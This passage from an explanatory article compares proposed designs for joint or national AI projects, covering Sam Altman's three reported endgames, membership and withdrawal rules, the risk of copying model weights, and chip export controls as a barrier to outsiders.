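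The second option, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Hassabis, was a CERN for AI. Inc. Russia reports that the main laboratories would merge or work under one organisation, which would supply models to member countries. In the third, one company would use self-improving AI to become so rich that it could deny everyone else computing power. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes his phrase for this, "melt everyone else's GPUs". He called this outcome terrible and said he had included it for completeness. He named it after Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist who has called for an international halt.

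OpenAI reportedly plans to choose an option within a year. Altman also told staff that the company must not lose ground to its competitors in the meantime. Every developer could make the same argument, so a merger would probably need governments to push all of them at once.

### Joining, leaving and copying

The designs differ most in how they would deal with countries and companies that stayed outside.

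| Design | Who could join? | Who could leave? | What would stop outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | American developers, willingly or under legal pressure | Staff could resign, but companies might need the government's consent | Export controls and secrecy, which would slow China but not stop it |
| European laboratory | The seven founders, and other states later | Members, under rules the founders have yet to publish | Nothing |
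| Body with sole rights | Any state that accepted the ban | A state that was willing to break with the treaty | Enforcement by the members, which might not reach non-members |
| US-led partnership | American allies and selected companies | Allies and companies, though some allies depend on American protection | Priority or sole access to the best chips |
| "Demis plan" | The leading laboratories, with states receiving models | Altman reportedly gave no rule | Altman reportedly gave no rule |

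A member's withdrawal would be a bigger problem for a joint AI project than it was for CERN. Spain could not take the accelerator when it left CERN, but a country leaving an AI project could keep a copy of the weights if it had been allowed to hold one, and its researchers would remember the training methods. Belfield suggests giving members access to a central model over the internet, or sending weights only to licensed and monitored organisations. Keeping the model central is safer, but it lets the host country cut off a partner during a dispute.

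Chips are the only barrier in the table that could hold back a determined outsider, and probably only for a time. More efficient training means an outsider needs fewer chips, and being cut off gives it a reason to make its own, just as American restrictions on satellite launches gave Europe a reason to build Ariane. A partnership that relied on chips would need to reach an agreement with China before losing its lead.
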